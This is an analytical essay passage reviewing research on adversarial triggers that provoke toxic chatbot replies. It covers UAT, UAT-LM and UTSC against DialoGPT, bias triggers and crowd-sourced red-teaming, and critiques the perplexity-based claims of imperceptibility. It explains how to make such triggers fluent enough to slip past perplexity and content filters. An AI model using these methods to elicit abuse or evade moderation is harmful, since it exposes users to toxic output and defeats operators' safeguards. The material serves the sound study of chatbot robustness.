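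Two annotators rated the claims at 4.48 out of 5 for quality on average. The fact checker's F1 was 0.635 on 156 claims built from the meaning-preserving triggers and 0.534 on 156 claims built from the original triggers. But the generator often produced claims with the wrong label. The first set should have had 52 claims with each label, but the annotators counted 67 supported, 28 refuted and 61 with insufficient evidence. The annotators also often disagreed about the labels, and a third person settled the contested cases.

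The last problem largely disappears in a chatbot attack, because a message to a chatbot has no correct label to preserve and only has to read well and provoke the reply the attacker wants. UTSC, the 2022 method that seeds a chatbot with a single trigger word, has the same two parts, although Mehrabi and colleagues present it as a modification of Wallace and colleagues' search.

### Bias triggers for DialoGPT

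Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) applied the gradient search to DialoGPT in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*. They studied regard, which is how a text affects the way people see a group. A sentence that calls someone a thief has negative regard, and one that calls someone an inspiration to her students has positive regard.

They first worked with GPT-2 and sentence openings such as "The woman was described as". If F(r, d) is the log-probability that the model gives to sample texts of regard r after the trigger and an opening about group d, the search for a bias-reducing trigger maximizes

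$$F(\text{neu},d_1)+F(\text{pos},d_1)+F(\text{neu},d_2)+F(\text{pos},d_2)-F(\text{neg},d_1)-F(\text{neg},d_2)$$

To induce bias instead, they rewarded negative texts about one group and positive texts about the other, and penalized the reverse. Both kinds of trigger worked on GPT-2.

They applied the same objective and search procedure to DialoGPT, but ran a new search for a bias-reducing trigger instead of reusing the GPT-2 triggers. They turned the openings into questions, such as what a person was known for, and used 80 first names common among Black or White Americans. Without a trigger, the replies had an average regard of 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names. With the trigger, the averages were 0.53 and 0.52. They were nearly the same for names not used in the search, so the trigger's effect was not limited to the names it was optimized on.

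The evidence for the original gap is weaker than the paper suggests. When Sheng and colleagues split the names at random 100 times, the gap between the two groups had a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.07 is a little over two standard deviations, which is suggestive, but they report a z-score of 22.7, apparently because they divided the standard deviation by the square root of 100.

The DialoGPT trigger reads as nonsense. It is a string of word fragments that starts with a university's initials and ends with two unrelated English words. Some GPT-2 triggers contained East Asian characters and scraps of text from shopping sites. Sheng and colleagues expected such nonsense from an unconstrained search. It didn't matter for their purpose, since an operator would add the trigger to each question without the user seeing it. The trigger's content can still appear in the reply, though. When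 the trigger was added to a question about a woman with a common Black name, DialoGPT's reply described her as a professor at the university whose initials were in the string.

*ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in large language models, later took up this protective use. It uses a classifier to label the model's own outputs as desirable or undesirable, then searches for a trigger that favors the desirable ones. For an attacker, the DialoGPT result meant that a short string could change the tone of the chatbot's answers to a whole class of ordinary questions, though the string would be as conspicuous as the 2019 triggers to anyone who saw it.

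### People paid to provoke chatbots

Attacks written by people are already in natural language. In 2019, Dinan, Weston and Humeau, in *Build it break it fix it for dialogue safety*, asked people to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would miss, then trained the classifier on those messages. The next year, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied the method to chatbots and called it Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

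Xu and colleagues told crowd workers to converse naturally with a chatbot while trying to make it reply offensively. Each conversation had 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. After every chatbot reply, the worker estimated what share of the population would find it unsafe. At least three other workers then labeled each message. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), the conference version of their paper, a reply counted as unsafe if the worker who provoked it thought at least half of the population would find it unsafe, or if at least half of all its raters marked it unsafe.

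The workers collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote about a third of those. In 79% of the conversations, the worker got at least one offensive reply, even though many of the chatbots had some form of protection. During collection, 46.6% of DialoGPT's replies were offensive, compared with 29.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and 9.9% for the same BlenderBot with a safety classifier. Xu and colleagues caution against ranking the chatbots by these figures, since the workers' experience varied over that time.

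For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues took 180 of the conversations, had each chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge only that reply. DialoGPT's replies were safe 52.8% of the time, BlenderBot's 55.0% and GPT-2's 59.4%. The workers had held all 180 conversations with versions of BlenderBot, so DialoGPT failed almost half the time on provocations that people had aimed at another system. On 180 hostile comments from Wikipedia discussions, which nobody had written to trap a chatbot, DialoGPT's replies were safe 68.3% of the time.

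### Why hostile messages worked better

Many workers began with swearing and other obvious abuse. Safety classifiers already caught these messages, so the messages were of little use for training better classifiers. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the instructions to suggest that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics. According to their statistical model, this raised the odds of an unsafe reply from the chatbot by about 20% and lowered the odds that the worker's own message was unsafe by about 30%.

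Open questions therefore worked better than the workers' first attempts, but offensive messages still worked best overall. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and to 12.9% of the safe ones. An attacker who asks a polite question will probably get past a content filter that might stop a hostile message, but is less likely to get an offensive reply.

The polite questions could still get past Xu and colleagues' best defenses. When a worker asked BlenderBot about its least favorite country, it answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there. Its safety classifier let the answer through, even though it had been trained on the new conversations. Neither the question nor the answer contains a word that a blocklist would catch. Xu and colleagues' raters judged only whether messages were offensive, not whether the workers' messages seemed suspicious.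 Some of the conversations would probably look odd to a moderator, since 42% contain at least three offensive or inappropriate messages from the worker.

### What human attacks cost

Xu and colleagues don't report what the work cost. They collected 5,784 conversations and three labels for every message, or about 237,000 labels. Annotators had to pass a test of at least ten questions, and the researchers removed those whose accuracy fell below 70%.

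Skill also mattered. Workers got more offensive replies as they did more tasks, and within a conversation their success rose with each turn, perhaps because they were discovering that chatbot's weaknesses. Workers who went on to do many tasks were better than the others from their first one. Someone who wants to test a new chatbot this way would have to find such people and pay them to learn its weaknesses. All the workers were English speakers in the United States, so the conversations reflect only what they found offensive and thought to try.

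Automatic searches cost far less than paid human attackers. NUTS took about two minutes on one graphics processor to find a trigger for the film-review classifier, and Sheng and colleagues' search took one to two hours. Mehrabi and colleagues call human attacks "costly and inherently not scalable", and wanted an automatic search that produced messages as natural as the paid workers' messages.

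## 2022: two ways to fit a trigger into a DialoGPT conversation

Mehrabi and colleagues designed two attacks that keep part of Wallace and colleagues' search but aim for readable messages. UAT-LM adds a language-model score to the search, so that it favors triggers to which DialoGPT assigns high probability. UTSC searches only for single words and uses a copy of DialoGPT to write a message containing each one. One motive was to get past filters. Another was to attack voice assistants, whose speech recognizers turn sounds into ordinary language, so a string of word fragments could never reach the chatbot. All the experiments used written text, though.

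### The UAT-LM objective

The plain search looks for the trigger *t* that makes a set *Y* of toxic texts as probable as possible. Mehrabi and colleagues write its objective as

$$f_{\text{UAT}}(t)=\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i\mid t,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

where *P* is a probability under DialoGPT and a higher value means a better trigger. Wallace and colleagues had used log(1 − p) in their loss for GPT-2. The change matters here because logarithms of p add up to the log-probability of a whole text, while logarithms of 1 − p do not.

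UAT-LM adds a second sum:

$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}}(t)=f_{\text{UAT}}(t)+\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{j=1}^{|t|}\log P(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

The inner part of the new sum is the log-likelihood of the trigger itself, log P(t). It does not depend on *y*, but it stands inside the sum over *Y*, so the program adds the same number once for every toxic text. With thirty toxic texts, it adds log P(t) thirty times. Each copy can then go with one toxic text:

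$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}}(t)=\sum_{y\in Y}\big[\log P(y\mid t)+\log P(t)\big]=\sum_{y\in Y}\log P(t,y)$$

The last step uses the fact that the probability of the trigger times the probability of the toxic text given the trigger is P(t, y), the probability that DialoGPT, with no preceding text, writes the trigger and then the toxic text. The equality is exact if the toxic text directly follows the trigger. If an end-of-turn token comes between them, the objective leaves out that token's probability.

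### Why the triggers became more toxic

UAT-LM triggers were more toxic than the plain ones, and Mehrabi and colleagues think this made them more effective. They don't explain why a fluency term should have this effect, but the joint probability suggests a reason. It can also be split the other way round:

$$\log P(t,y)=\log P(y)+\log P(t\mid y)$$

The toxic texts are fixed, so log P(y) is the same for every trigger. UAT-LM therefore only has to maximize log P(t | y), the log-probability that *t* came before *y*, given *y*. This means it searches for the opening most likely to precede a set of hateful texts. DialoGPT learned from Reddit which comments tend to precede others, and Baheti and colleagues found that replies in offensive Reddit threads are often offensive themselves.

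The invented numbers below show how this works for three triggers of six tokens each.

| Trigger | log P(t) | Average log P(y given t) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumbled word fragments | −80 | −28 | −108 |
| Polite question | −22 | −50 | −72 |
| Hostile remark | −30 | −34 | −64 |

The plain search would choose the fragments, because they make the toxic texts most probable. A search using only the language model would choose the polite question. UAT-LM chooses the hostile remark, which is nearly the best by both measures. So the language-model term, which should help a trigger pass a perplexity filter, can make a content filter more likely to stop it.

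The triggers a search finds depend on the training data. In He and Glass's Ubuntu chats, threats usually appeared next to harmless questions about stopping a program, and their search returned triggers of that kind. On Reddit, threats more often appear next to insults.

### A fixed weight and no conversation history

In He and Glass's objective, both terms were averages per word, and the weight λ was adjustable. UAT-LM has no visible weight, but dividing its objective for one target by the target's length *m* reveals one. If *n* is the trigger's length, the result is

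$$\frac{1}{m}\log P(y\mid t)+\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\log P(t)$$

This has the same form as He and Glass's objective with λ = n/m. A six-token trigger and ten-token targets give a λ of 0.6, compared with 1 in the 2018 search. Twenty-token targets would lower it to 0.3, and a one-token trigger with ten-token targets would give 0.1. The weight on fluency therefore falls as the toxic texts get longer, which makes the search more likely to return gibberish again.

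Unlike He and Glass's search, UAT-LM has no fluency limit. It can stop at a trigger that is still far from fluent, and it can keep making a readable trigger more ordinary even when that makes it less effective at eliciting the toxic texts. The first problem was more serious in practice, since GPT-2 gave the UAT-LM triggers an average perplexity of about 10,000. The search also still starts from "the" repeated six times and changes one token at a time, so it may never reach the fluent triggers that score best.

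An adjustable weight doesn't guarantee a sensible trade-off either. For their attack on movie-review classifiers, Arockiaraj and colleagues penalized perplexity itself instead of its logarithm and multiplied it by 0.00005. A perplexity of 100,000 then gives a penalty of 5, about the same as the largest classifier loss they saw, while a perplexity of 1,000 gives a penalty of 0.05. This removes the wildest strings but barely separates odd phrases from normal ones, so they also allowed only three-word triggers with common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun.

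The other weakness of UAT-LM is that its language-model term scores each trigger token given only the trigger tokens before it, so a trigger gets the same score whatever the conversation is about. A different weight would not have fixed this. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that even a sensible trigger will not generally fit the conversation. They could have replaced P(t) with the probability of the trigger given the conversation so far, but then the program would have to run a new search for every conversation, and the trigger would no longer be universal.

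### UTSC: a message built on one word

UTSC stands for unigram trigger with selection criteria, and a unigram here is a single token. The adversary's program works in four steps:

1. It runs the plain search ten times for a trigger one token long, each time from a different starting word such as "the", "a" or "an". This gives a collection of trigger words.
2. For each word, it gives the adversary's DialoGPT the conversation so far and then the word. DialoGPT continues from there, so there are ten candidate messages, each with its own trigger word.
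3. It scores each candidate with a toxicity classifier, or with several classifiers and takes the average.
4. It sends one of the candidates, according to a rule about the scores.

No step measures fluency. The method relies on DialoGPT to write something that reads well and follows from the conversation. If the trigger word is *w*, the conversation so far is *h* and the message has *N* tokens, then

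$$\log P(\text{message}\mid h)=\log P(w\mid h)+\sum_{j=2}^{N}\log P(x_j\mid h,w,x_2,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

Only the first term involves a token that the search chose for its effect, since DialoGPT generated the others because they were probable. If the trigger word is 10 nats less probable than an ordinary word, it raises the average in an eight-token message by 1.25 nats per token and multiplies the perplexity by exp(1.25), about 3.5. If all the tokens in a six-token trigger are 10 nats less probable, the perplexity is about 22,000 times as high.

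Because the trigger word comes first, it also influences the rest of the message. In an example from Mehrabi and colleagues, the conversation began with someone who adores cats. One version of UTSC called the cat a racist in a two-word message, and another produced a three-word phrase about a letter of disapproval. Both are grammatical fragments and one mentions the cat, but neither is what most people would say next.

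Unlike the 2019 triggers, the message is new in every conversation, and only the ten words are universal. The adversary needs the chatbot's gradients to find those words, but afterward needs only a copy of DialoGPT and a classifier.

### Three rules for choosing a candidate

Mehrabi and colleagues tried three rules. If candidate *i* has the toxicity score *xᵢ* and *T* is the threshold above which a message counts as toxic, the rules are

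$$\text{UTSC-1: }\arg\max_i x_i\qquad \text{UTSC-2: }\arg\min_i\{x_i : x_i\ge T\}\qquad \text{UTSC-3: }\arg\min_i x_i$$

UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate, because Xu and colleagues had found that offensive messages provoke the most offensive replies. UTSC-2 sends the least toxic candidate that still counts as toxic, and UTSC-3 sends the least toxic candidate of all.

Suppose six candidate messages scored 0.08, 0.31, 0.47, 0.56, 0.72 and 0.88 for toxicity, and the threshold was 0.5. UTSC-1 would send the message that scored 0.88, UTSC-2 the one that scored 0.56 and UTSC-3 the one that scored 0.08. Without the three highest-scoring messages, none would count as toxic, so UTSC-2 would fall back on the most toxic one left and send the same message as UTSC-1, the one that scored 0.47.

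Mehrabi and colleagues also tried choosing candidates by length, which made no clear difference. They mention that an attacker could choose by perplexity, but did not try it.

### The experiment

The adversary and the defender were both copies of the small version of DialoGPT, so the adversary could run its search on the same model it was attacking. Someone attacking a company's chatbot would not normally have this advantage.

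Each of the 100 conversations started from a context sentence that set the topic. Mehrabi and colleagues drew 50 at random from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations on neutral subjects, and 50 from a collection of Reddit threads on more sensitive subjects. The two chatbots then alternated for ten turns, and the adversary sent its attack on the third. Attack effectiveness is the percentage of the 100 conversations in which the attack provoked a toxic reply.

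The UAT and UAT-LM triggers were six tokens long. Unless Mehrabi and colleagues say otherwise, the adversary chose its UTSC messages by the average score of three classifiers (Toxic-bert, Perspective API and the ParlAI safety classifier). The same classifiers judged the defender's replies. The researchers ran the whole experiment once.

### How often the attacks worked

UTSC-1 and UAT-LM were the most effective attacks according to Toxic-bert and Perspective API, but the plain search's gibberish triggers were the most effective according to the safety classifier. UTSC-3 was the least effective, followed by UTSC-2.

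Mehrabi and colleagues show most of these results in bar charts without exact numbers. In the charts that separate neutral from sensitive topics, the scale ends at 12% for Toxic-bert, 16% for Perspective API and 40% for the safety classifier. The safety classifier therefore probably labeled about three times as many replies toxic as Toxic-bert did. This fits the team's description of Toxic-bert as the least sensitive of the three and the safety classifier as the most sensitive. Perspective API agreed most closely with human judgments. Crowd workers who read the replies to UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1 called about 20% of them toxic, close to the share Perspective API labeled toxic.

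Gaps of this size between classifiers are normal. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* reports a test in which several tools checked the same replies from the smallest BlenderBot. When the incoming messages resembled real, noisy conversation, Perspective API flagged 3.89% of the replies and a safety classifier flagged 15.56%. When the messages were unsafe but not written as attacks, Perspective API flagged 8.33% and the safety classifier 22.22%. An attack on DialoGPT could therefore look two or three times as effective just because it was measured with a more sensitive classifier.

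A classifier can also label a broad range of replies as toxic, from rude to racist, and a single percentage covers them all. In the conversation about cats, the defender replied to both messages that it hates cats, and Mehrabi and colleagues present this as a toxic reply that their defense then replaced. That reply is rude to a cat lover, but it is much milder than the racist texts that the 2019 search aimed for.

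The attacks worked at least as well on neutral topics as on sensitive ones. This is plausible if the reply depends mainly on the last message, because the adversary's message is hostile whatever the topic.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tried to provoke DialoGPT themselves and succeeded in 10% of their attempts, which they describe as in line with the automatic attacks. People could probably do better than 10%. Xu and colleagues' paid workers achieved 46.6% against DialoGPT, though the two figures are hard to compare because different people judged the replies by a different standard.

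### Does the attack only fool the classifier?

The adversary chooses its message with the same classifiers that later judge the defender's reply. If a classifier makes systematic errors, the adversary might exploit them, and the success rate would then be a poor measure of real abuse. Mehrabi and colleagues tested this by letting the adversary use only one classifier and having the other two judge the replies.

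When the adversary chose its UTSC-1 messages with Toxic-bert alone, the attack was about as effective, as measured by Perspective API and the safety classifier, as when it used all three classifiers. The other combinations gave similar results. The average Perspective score of the replies also hardly changed, at 0.19 with only Toxic-bert, 0.20 with only the safety classifier, and 0.21 with only Perspective API or with all three.

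Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the defender produces genuinely toxic language. The transfer test supports this, but the classifiers are not fully independent, because Unitary trained Toxic-bert on comments that Jigsaw had released. If both classifiers make the same mistake, such as treating any strong dislike as abuse, the test will not reveal it. The crowd workers' 20% is better evidence, since people are less likely to make the same mistakes as a classifier.

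### Polite messages and toxic replies

The clearest numbers in the paper are Perspective scores for both sides of the exchange.

| Rule | Attack message, average | Attack message, highest | Reply, average | Reply, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| UTSC-2 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Replies were more toxic when the adversary's message was more toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues also report the variances, so the reader can check whether chance could explain the differences. For the replies, the variances are 0.05 for UTSC-1, 0.02 for UTSC-2 and 0.01 for UTSC-3. With 100 conversations, the standard error of the average is √(0.05/100), or about 0.022, for UTSC-1 and 0.01 for UTSC-3. The gap between their averages, 0.21 and 0.11, is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due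 to chance. The gaps between UTSC-2 and each of the other two are a little over twice their standard errors, which is weaker evidence.

An average reply score of 0.21 could come from a few toxic replies among many harmless ones, so the typical reply need not have been slightly toxic. For example, the average would be 0.21 if a fifth of the replies scored around 0.7 and the rest around 0.09. That pattern would fit the crowd workers' count.

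The average UTSC-1 attack message scores above the usual content-filter threshold of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported variance of 0.02, a filter on incoming messages would stop more than three quarters of these messages. It would stop none of the UTSC-3 messages, since the highest scored 0.45.

UTSC-3 is therefore the version that best fits the idea of a harmless-looking trigger, and the table limits how well it can have worked. The highest reply score was 0.64, so at least one reply was toxic by Perspective API's count. An upper limit follows from the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, according to which the share of values at least *d* above the average is at most

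$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

where σ² is the variance. A toxic reply scores at least 0.5, which is 0.39 above the average of 0.11. With a variance of 0.01, the share is at most 6%, or 9% after allowing for rounding in the printed figures. UTSC-3 thus got between one and nine toxic replies in 100 conversations. Because the same calculation allows up to about 40 for UTSC-1, it cannot settle how much stronger UTSC-1 was.

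The figures for UTSC-2 do not seem to match its rule. Its messages scored 0.39 on average, so at least 22 of the 100 must have scored below 0.5. Those low scores could be explained by disagreement between the classifiers or by a lack of toxic candidates. But the mismatch remains when the adversary uses Perspective API alone, with its threshold of 0.5. UTSC-2 should then send either the same message as UTSC-1 or one that scores closer to the threshold. The reported averages and variances instead imply that UTSC-2's messages were typically farther from the threshold, by 0.24 compared with 0.18 for UTSC-1. Perhaps the program chose a milder message than the paper describes when no candidate was toxic. UTSC-2's results may therefore not show the effect of sending messages that are only just toxic.

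### How much the trigger word does

In UTSC, the trigger word and the choice among ten candidates could each help provoke a toxic reply. Mehrabi and colleagues did not set out to separate these effects, but one of their comparisons helps. Their defense masks the words that an attribution method identifies as responsible for a toxic reply. As a baseline, they masked the trigger itself and had the defender reply again. A real defender could not do this, because the trigger would be unknown.

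The table gives the share of toxic replies that disappeared, apparently by Toxic-bert's count.

| Attack | Masked | Toxic replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | the trigger word | 75% |
| UTSC-2 | the trigger word | 50% |
| UTSC-3 | the trigger word | 0% |
| UAT | one token | 71% |
| UAT | all six tokens | 71% |
| UAT-LM | one token | 55% |
| UAT-LM | all six tokens | 77% |

For UTSC-1, three quarters of the toxic replies depended on the trigger word being visible. In the other quarter, the rest of the message or the conversation was enough to produce a toxic reply. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that the words DialoGPT writes after the trigger can be more toxic than the trigger. Masking the trigger may therefore understate its effect, because the later words it influenced stay in the message.

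Masking may also overstate it. If the defender draws its words at random, it would not always repeat a toxic reply to the same message, so some would disappear without any masking. A fair comparison would have the defender reply again to the unmasked message, but the paper reports no such test.

The 50% and 0% figures also rest on very few conversations. UTSC-3 got at most nine toxic replies by Perspective API's count and probably fewer by Toxic-bert's, which is less sensitive. The 0% could mean that there was only one toxic reply and it was still toxic after the masking. That result is weak evidence that the word has no effect in polite messages, though it fits the low reply scores.

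For the plain search, masking one token removed as many toxic replies as masking all six, so the effect probably depended mostly on a single token. This is compatible with Wallace and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 rarely wrote explicit racism when the prompt was only the last word of their trigger, because a token can be necessary for an effect without being enough to cause it.

It is unclear how much of UTSC-1's strength comes from choosing the most toxic of ten candidates. Suppose an ordinary DialoGPT message has a 5% chance of counting as toxic. Among ten independent messages without a trigger word, the chance of at least one being toxic would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An adversary with a toxicity classifier could then provoke the defender without any gradient search. Mehrabi and colleagues did not include this comparison, so the paper does not show that searching for trigger words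 is worth the effort.

### What 20% of 100 conversations can show

The crowd workers' figure of about 20% for each attack comes from 100 conversations. The standard error of such a percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}}=0.04$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Three workers read each conversation, which makes the individual labels more reliable but does not add conversations. The interval also leaves out the luck of the search, since a second run would return different triggers and might find better or worse ones.

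The ranking of UTSC-1, UAT-LM and the plain search is uncertain, especially as it changes with the classifier. If the attacks had been tested on separate sets of 100 conversations, two of them would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. They actually started from the same 100 context sentences, so comparing them conversation by conversation could detect smaller differences, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed. The comparison between neutral and sensitive topics is even weaker. With 50 conversations of each kind, a rate of 20% has a confidence interval from 9% to 31%, so the results do not rule out a sizable difference.

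DialoGPT sometimes gives toxic replies when nobody attacks it, so an attack's success rate must also be compared with a baseline. Mehrabi and colleagues measured one and show it as a bar in their charts, but they give no number for it and do not discuss it in the text.

Other evidence gives only a rough idea of the baseline. When Baheti and colleagues had DialoGPT reply to 500 offensive Reddit threads without a trigger, their classifier labeled about 30% of the replies offensive. That is more than the 20% for the 2022 attacks, but the threads were already offensive and the classifier was different. The rate for neutral topics is surely lower.

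In the masking test, Mehrabi and colleagues hid all six tokens of a UAT or UAT-LM trigger, which presumably made up the adversary's whole message. The defender still gave between 23% and 29% of its toxic replies. About a quarter of the successes of these two attacks might therefore have happened without the trigger.

A toxic reply rate of 20% under attack would be hard to attribute to chance if DialoGPT gave toxic replies in 5% of conversations without an attack, but it could easily be noise if that baseline were 15%.

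## How the 2022 study measured imperceptibility

Mehrabi and colleagues used two measurements to support the word "imperceptible." They computed the perplexity of the attack messages under GPT-2, and they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate attacked conversations. UTSC-1, which has DialoGPT write a message around one trigger word, did much better on both than the plain search (UAT) and UAT-LM. But neither measurement tested whether a filter or a person could tell attacks from ordinary messages.

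### Why the triggers had to read well

Mehrabi and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting readable triggers, and each calls for a different test. The most obvious reason is to get past a filter. They argue that a language model can easily flag the 2019 triggers, and they write that their own "cannot be easily detected using anomaly detection techniques". Testing this claim requires running such a technique on a mixture of attacks and ordinary messages.

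Voice assistants were another reason to make the triggers fluent. A spoken message only has to be transcribed correctly to reach one, whether or not a person would find it odd. The team could have tested whether triggers meet that requirement by reading them aloud to a speech recognizer and checking the transcripts.

Mehrabi and colleagues also point out that ordinary users could set off readable triggers by accident, so a defense against them would help even a chatbot that nobody attacks. In 2018, He and Glass had a similar concern when they searched for messages a user might plausibly send. This reason for a defense depends on how likely people are to type such messages, whether or not anyone would notice the trigger. Perplexity is a reasonable, if rough, measure of that likelihood. Mehrabi and colleagues add that even a success rate of 10% to 20% is a major risk for a chatbot with many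 users.

### Four average perplexities

Mehrabi and colleagues report a rounded average perplexity for each of three attacks and for DialoGPT conversations without an attack. Converting these figures to nats per token makes them easier to compare with each other and with uniform guessing, which gives 10.8 nats per token.

| Text | Average perplexity under GPT-2 | Nats per token | Compared with uniform guessing |
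|---|---|---|---|
| UAT triggers | about 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 5.3 nats worse |
| UAT-LM triggers | about 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.6 nats better |
| UTSC-1 messages | about 160 | 5.1 | 5.7 nats better |
| Conversations without an attack | about 39 | 3.7 | 7.2 nats better |

On average, GPT-2 assigned the tokens in the UAT triggers a probability of about one in ten million, some 200 times lower than if it had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

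The language-model term in UAT-LM lowered perplexity by a factor of about a thousand, but the result is only slightly better than uniform guessing. One possible cause is that the search and the evaluation used different models. The search favored triggers that were probable under DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit, while perplexity was measured with GPT-2. An opening that is common on Reddit may have a higher perplexity under GPT-2. A poor search is probably the bigger cause, since a fluent six-token phrase would score far below 10,000 under either model.

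UTSC-1 messages are close to ordinary DialoGPT talk, though their perplexity is about four times as high. The difference is 1.4 nats per token, or about 11 nats over an eight-token message, and the trigger word alone could account for all of it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a similar effect. Among the sample texts it discusses, the one with the highest perplexity was well formed but used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

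Average perplexity fell by a factor of more than 60,000 from the earlier UAT triggers to UTSC-1, which makes it more likely that users could set off toxic replies by accident. At UAT's average, a particular six-token string has a probability of about 10⁻⁴² under GPT-2, so no user will ever type it by chance. A particular eight-token UTSC-1 message is also improbable, at around 10⁻¹⁸, but so is any ordinary sentence of that length, at around 10⁻¹³. Many different messages could have the same effect, and a popular chatbot receives a great many messages, so an accidental trigger of this kind is quite possible.

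### What an average says about a filter

Mehrabi and colleagues write that the perplexity figures confirm that their attacks are more fluent and natural, "and thus more imperceptible". This is reasonable as a comparison with the plain search, but it doesn't show that a perplexity filter would miss UTSC-1, because a filter has to judge each message separately.

Mehrabi and colleagues did not run a perplexity filter, so they did not show that one would fail to stop their attacks. To show that, they would have had to choose a perplexity limit and report the share of attacks it blocks and the share of ordinary messages it blocks by mistake (the false-alarm rate).

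The team published only average scores, but the share of attacks a filter would stop also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose the nats per token of ordinary messages and of UTSC-1 messages both follow bell curves whose centers are 1.4 nats apart, and an operator sets the filter's limit so that it blocks 5% of ordinary messages. The filter would stop about 88% of the attacks if both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, but about 24% if the standard deviation is 1.5 nats.

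An average of perplexities is also sensitive to a few extreme values, because perplexity is an exponential. If message *k* has an average of *ℓₖ* nats per token, the usual average over *K* messages is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\ell_k}$$

An average perplexity of 160 could come from 100 messages that all score between 120 and 200, or from 99 that score 60 and one that scores 10,060. A perplexity limit of 100 would block every message in the first case but only one in the second. A single UAT-LM trigger with a perplexity of a million could raise the average of 100 triggers to about 10,000, even if the others were perfectly readable. The averages for UAT and UAT-LM may also come from only a few different strings, since a universal trigger stays the same across conversations.

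One remedy is to average the logarithms before taking the exponential. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which compares real and simulated chatbot users, adds up the log-probabilities of all the messages, divides by the total number of tokens and only then converts the result to a perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\sum_k N_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_k N_k}\Big)$$

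where *Nₖ* is the number of tokens in message *k*. For two messages of equal length with 3.5 and 7 nats per token, the individual perplexities are 33 and 1,097. Their plain average is 565, but the pooled perplexity is 191. Mehrabi and colleagues do not say which method they used. If they took the plain average, the nats in the table above are upper limits, and a typical message may have had fewer.

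The 2022 study also does not specify whether GPT-2 scored each attack message alone or together with the conversation before it. The figure of 39 is for "unaltered DialoGPT conversations", which may mean whole conversations. GPT-2 has little context for predicting the first words of a text, so short texts tend to have higher perplexities than long ones of the same quality. If the first token has a loss of 8 nats and each later token has a loss of 3, an eight-token message has a perplexity of about 38 and an eighty-token conversation one of about 21. Length could therefore explain part of the fourfold gap between UTSC-1 and ordinary conversation.

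Apart from these problems with averaging, perplexity matches human judgment better for whole systems than for single sentences. Many researchers use it as a stand-in for human opinion, and *Using Synthetic Data for Conversational Response Generation in Low-resource Settings* (2022) cites evidence that it correlates very well with how natural people find a conversation. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) tested it on programs that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones, or the reverse. For formal output, GPT-2's perplexity ranked eight systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.96. For 320 individual sentences, the correlation was only 0.52, though this was calculated with a different measure that usually gives lower values. For informal output, the figures were 0.65 and 0.35. The last figure is the most relevant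 to chatbots, because chat messages are informal and a filter has to judge them individually.

### DialoGPT's own talk as the baseline

The 39 is also the perplexity of text that a chatbot wrote, which is often more predictable than the human messages an operator's filter would mostly screen. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) used the small version of GPT-2 to score answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers had low perplexities that lay close together, while the human answers more often had high ones, with a long tail. A very low perplexity can even be a sign of machine text. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of programs that rewrite AI text in a human style, human text scored 23.69 under GPT-2 and one model's output scored 9.03.

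DialoGPT's text may be especially predictable to GPT-2 because the two models have the same design and split text into the same tokens. Real users' messages would therefore probably have scored above 39. The formality study's informal sentences, all written by people, give an idea of how far above. They averaged 76 and 115 in two collections when scored by a GPT-2 with extra training on informal text, and 143 and 270 when the extra training was on formal text. UTSC-1's score of 160 is within this range.

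Abusive text written by people also has high perplexity. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which tested a way of making language models less toxic, measured the largest GPT-2's perplexity at 29 on Wikipedia and between 110 and 207 on collections of toxic text. Mehrabi and colleagues used the small GPT-2, which would probably give the same texts higher perplexity. The fourfold gap between UTSC-1 and ordinary talk may therefore come partly from the abuse in UTSC-1's messages rather than from odd trigger words.

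By this comparison, the perplexity evidence probably understates how well UTSC-1 would evade a perplexity filter. An operator who set the limit low enough to stop most UTSC-1 messages would likely block many real users too. But if the messages score like ordinary abuse because they are ordinary abuse, a content filter is the more natural defense, and perplexity doesn't measure how well they would evade one.

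### The ratings

The human study asked more of the attacks, because it also covered relevance and coherence. Mehrabi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers read 100 conversations for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Three workers judged each conversation, which gave 900 sets of ratings. The workers rated three qualities on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good):

- the fluency of the attack message
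- its relevance to the earlier messages
- the coherence of the conversation as a whole

They also answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply to the attack was toxic.

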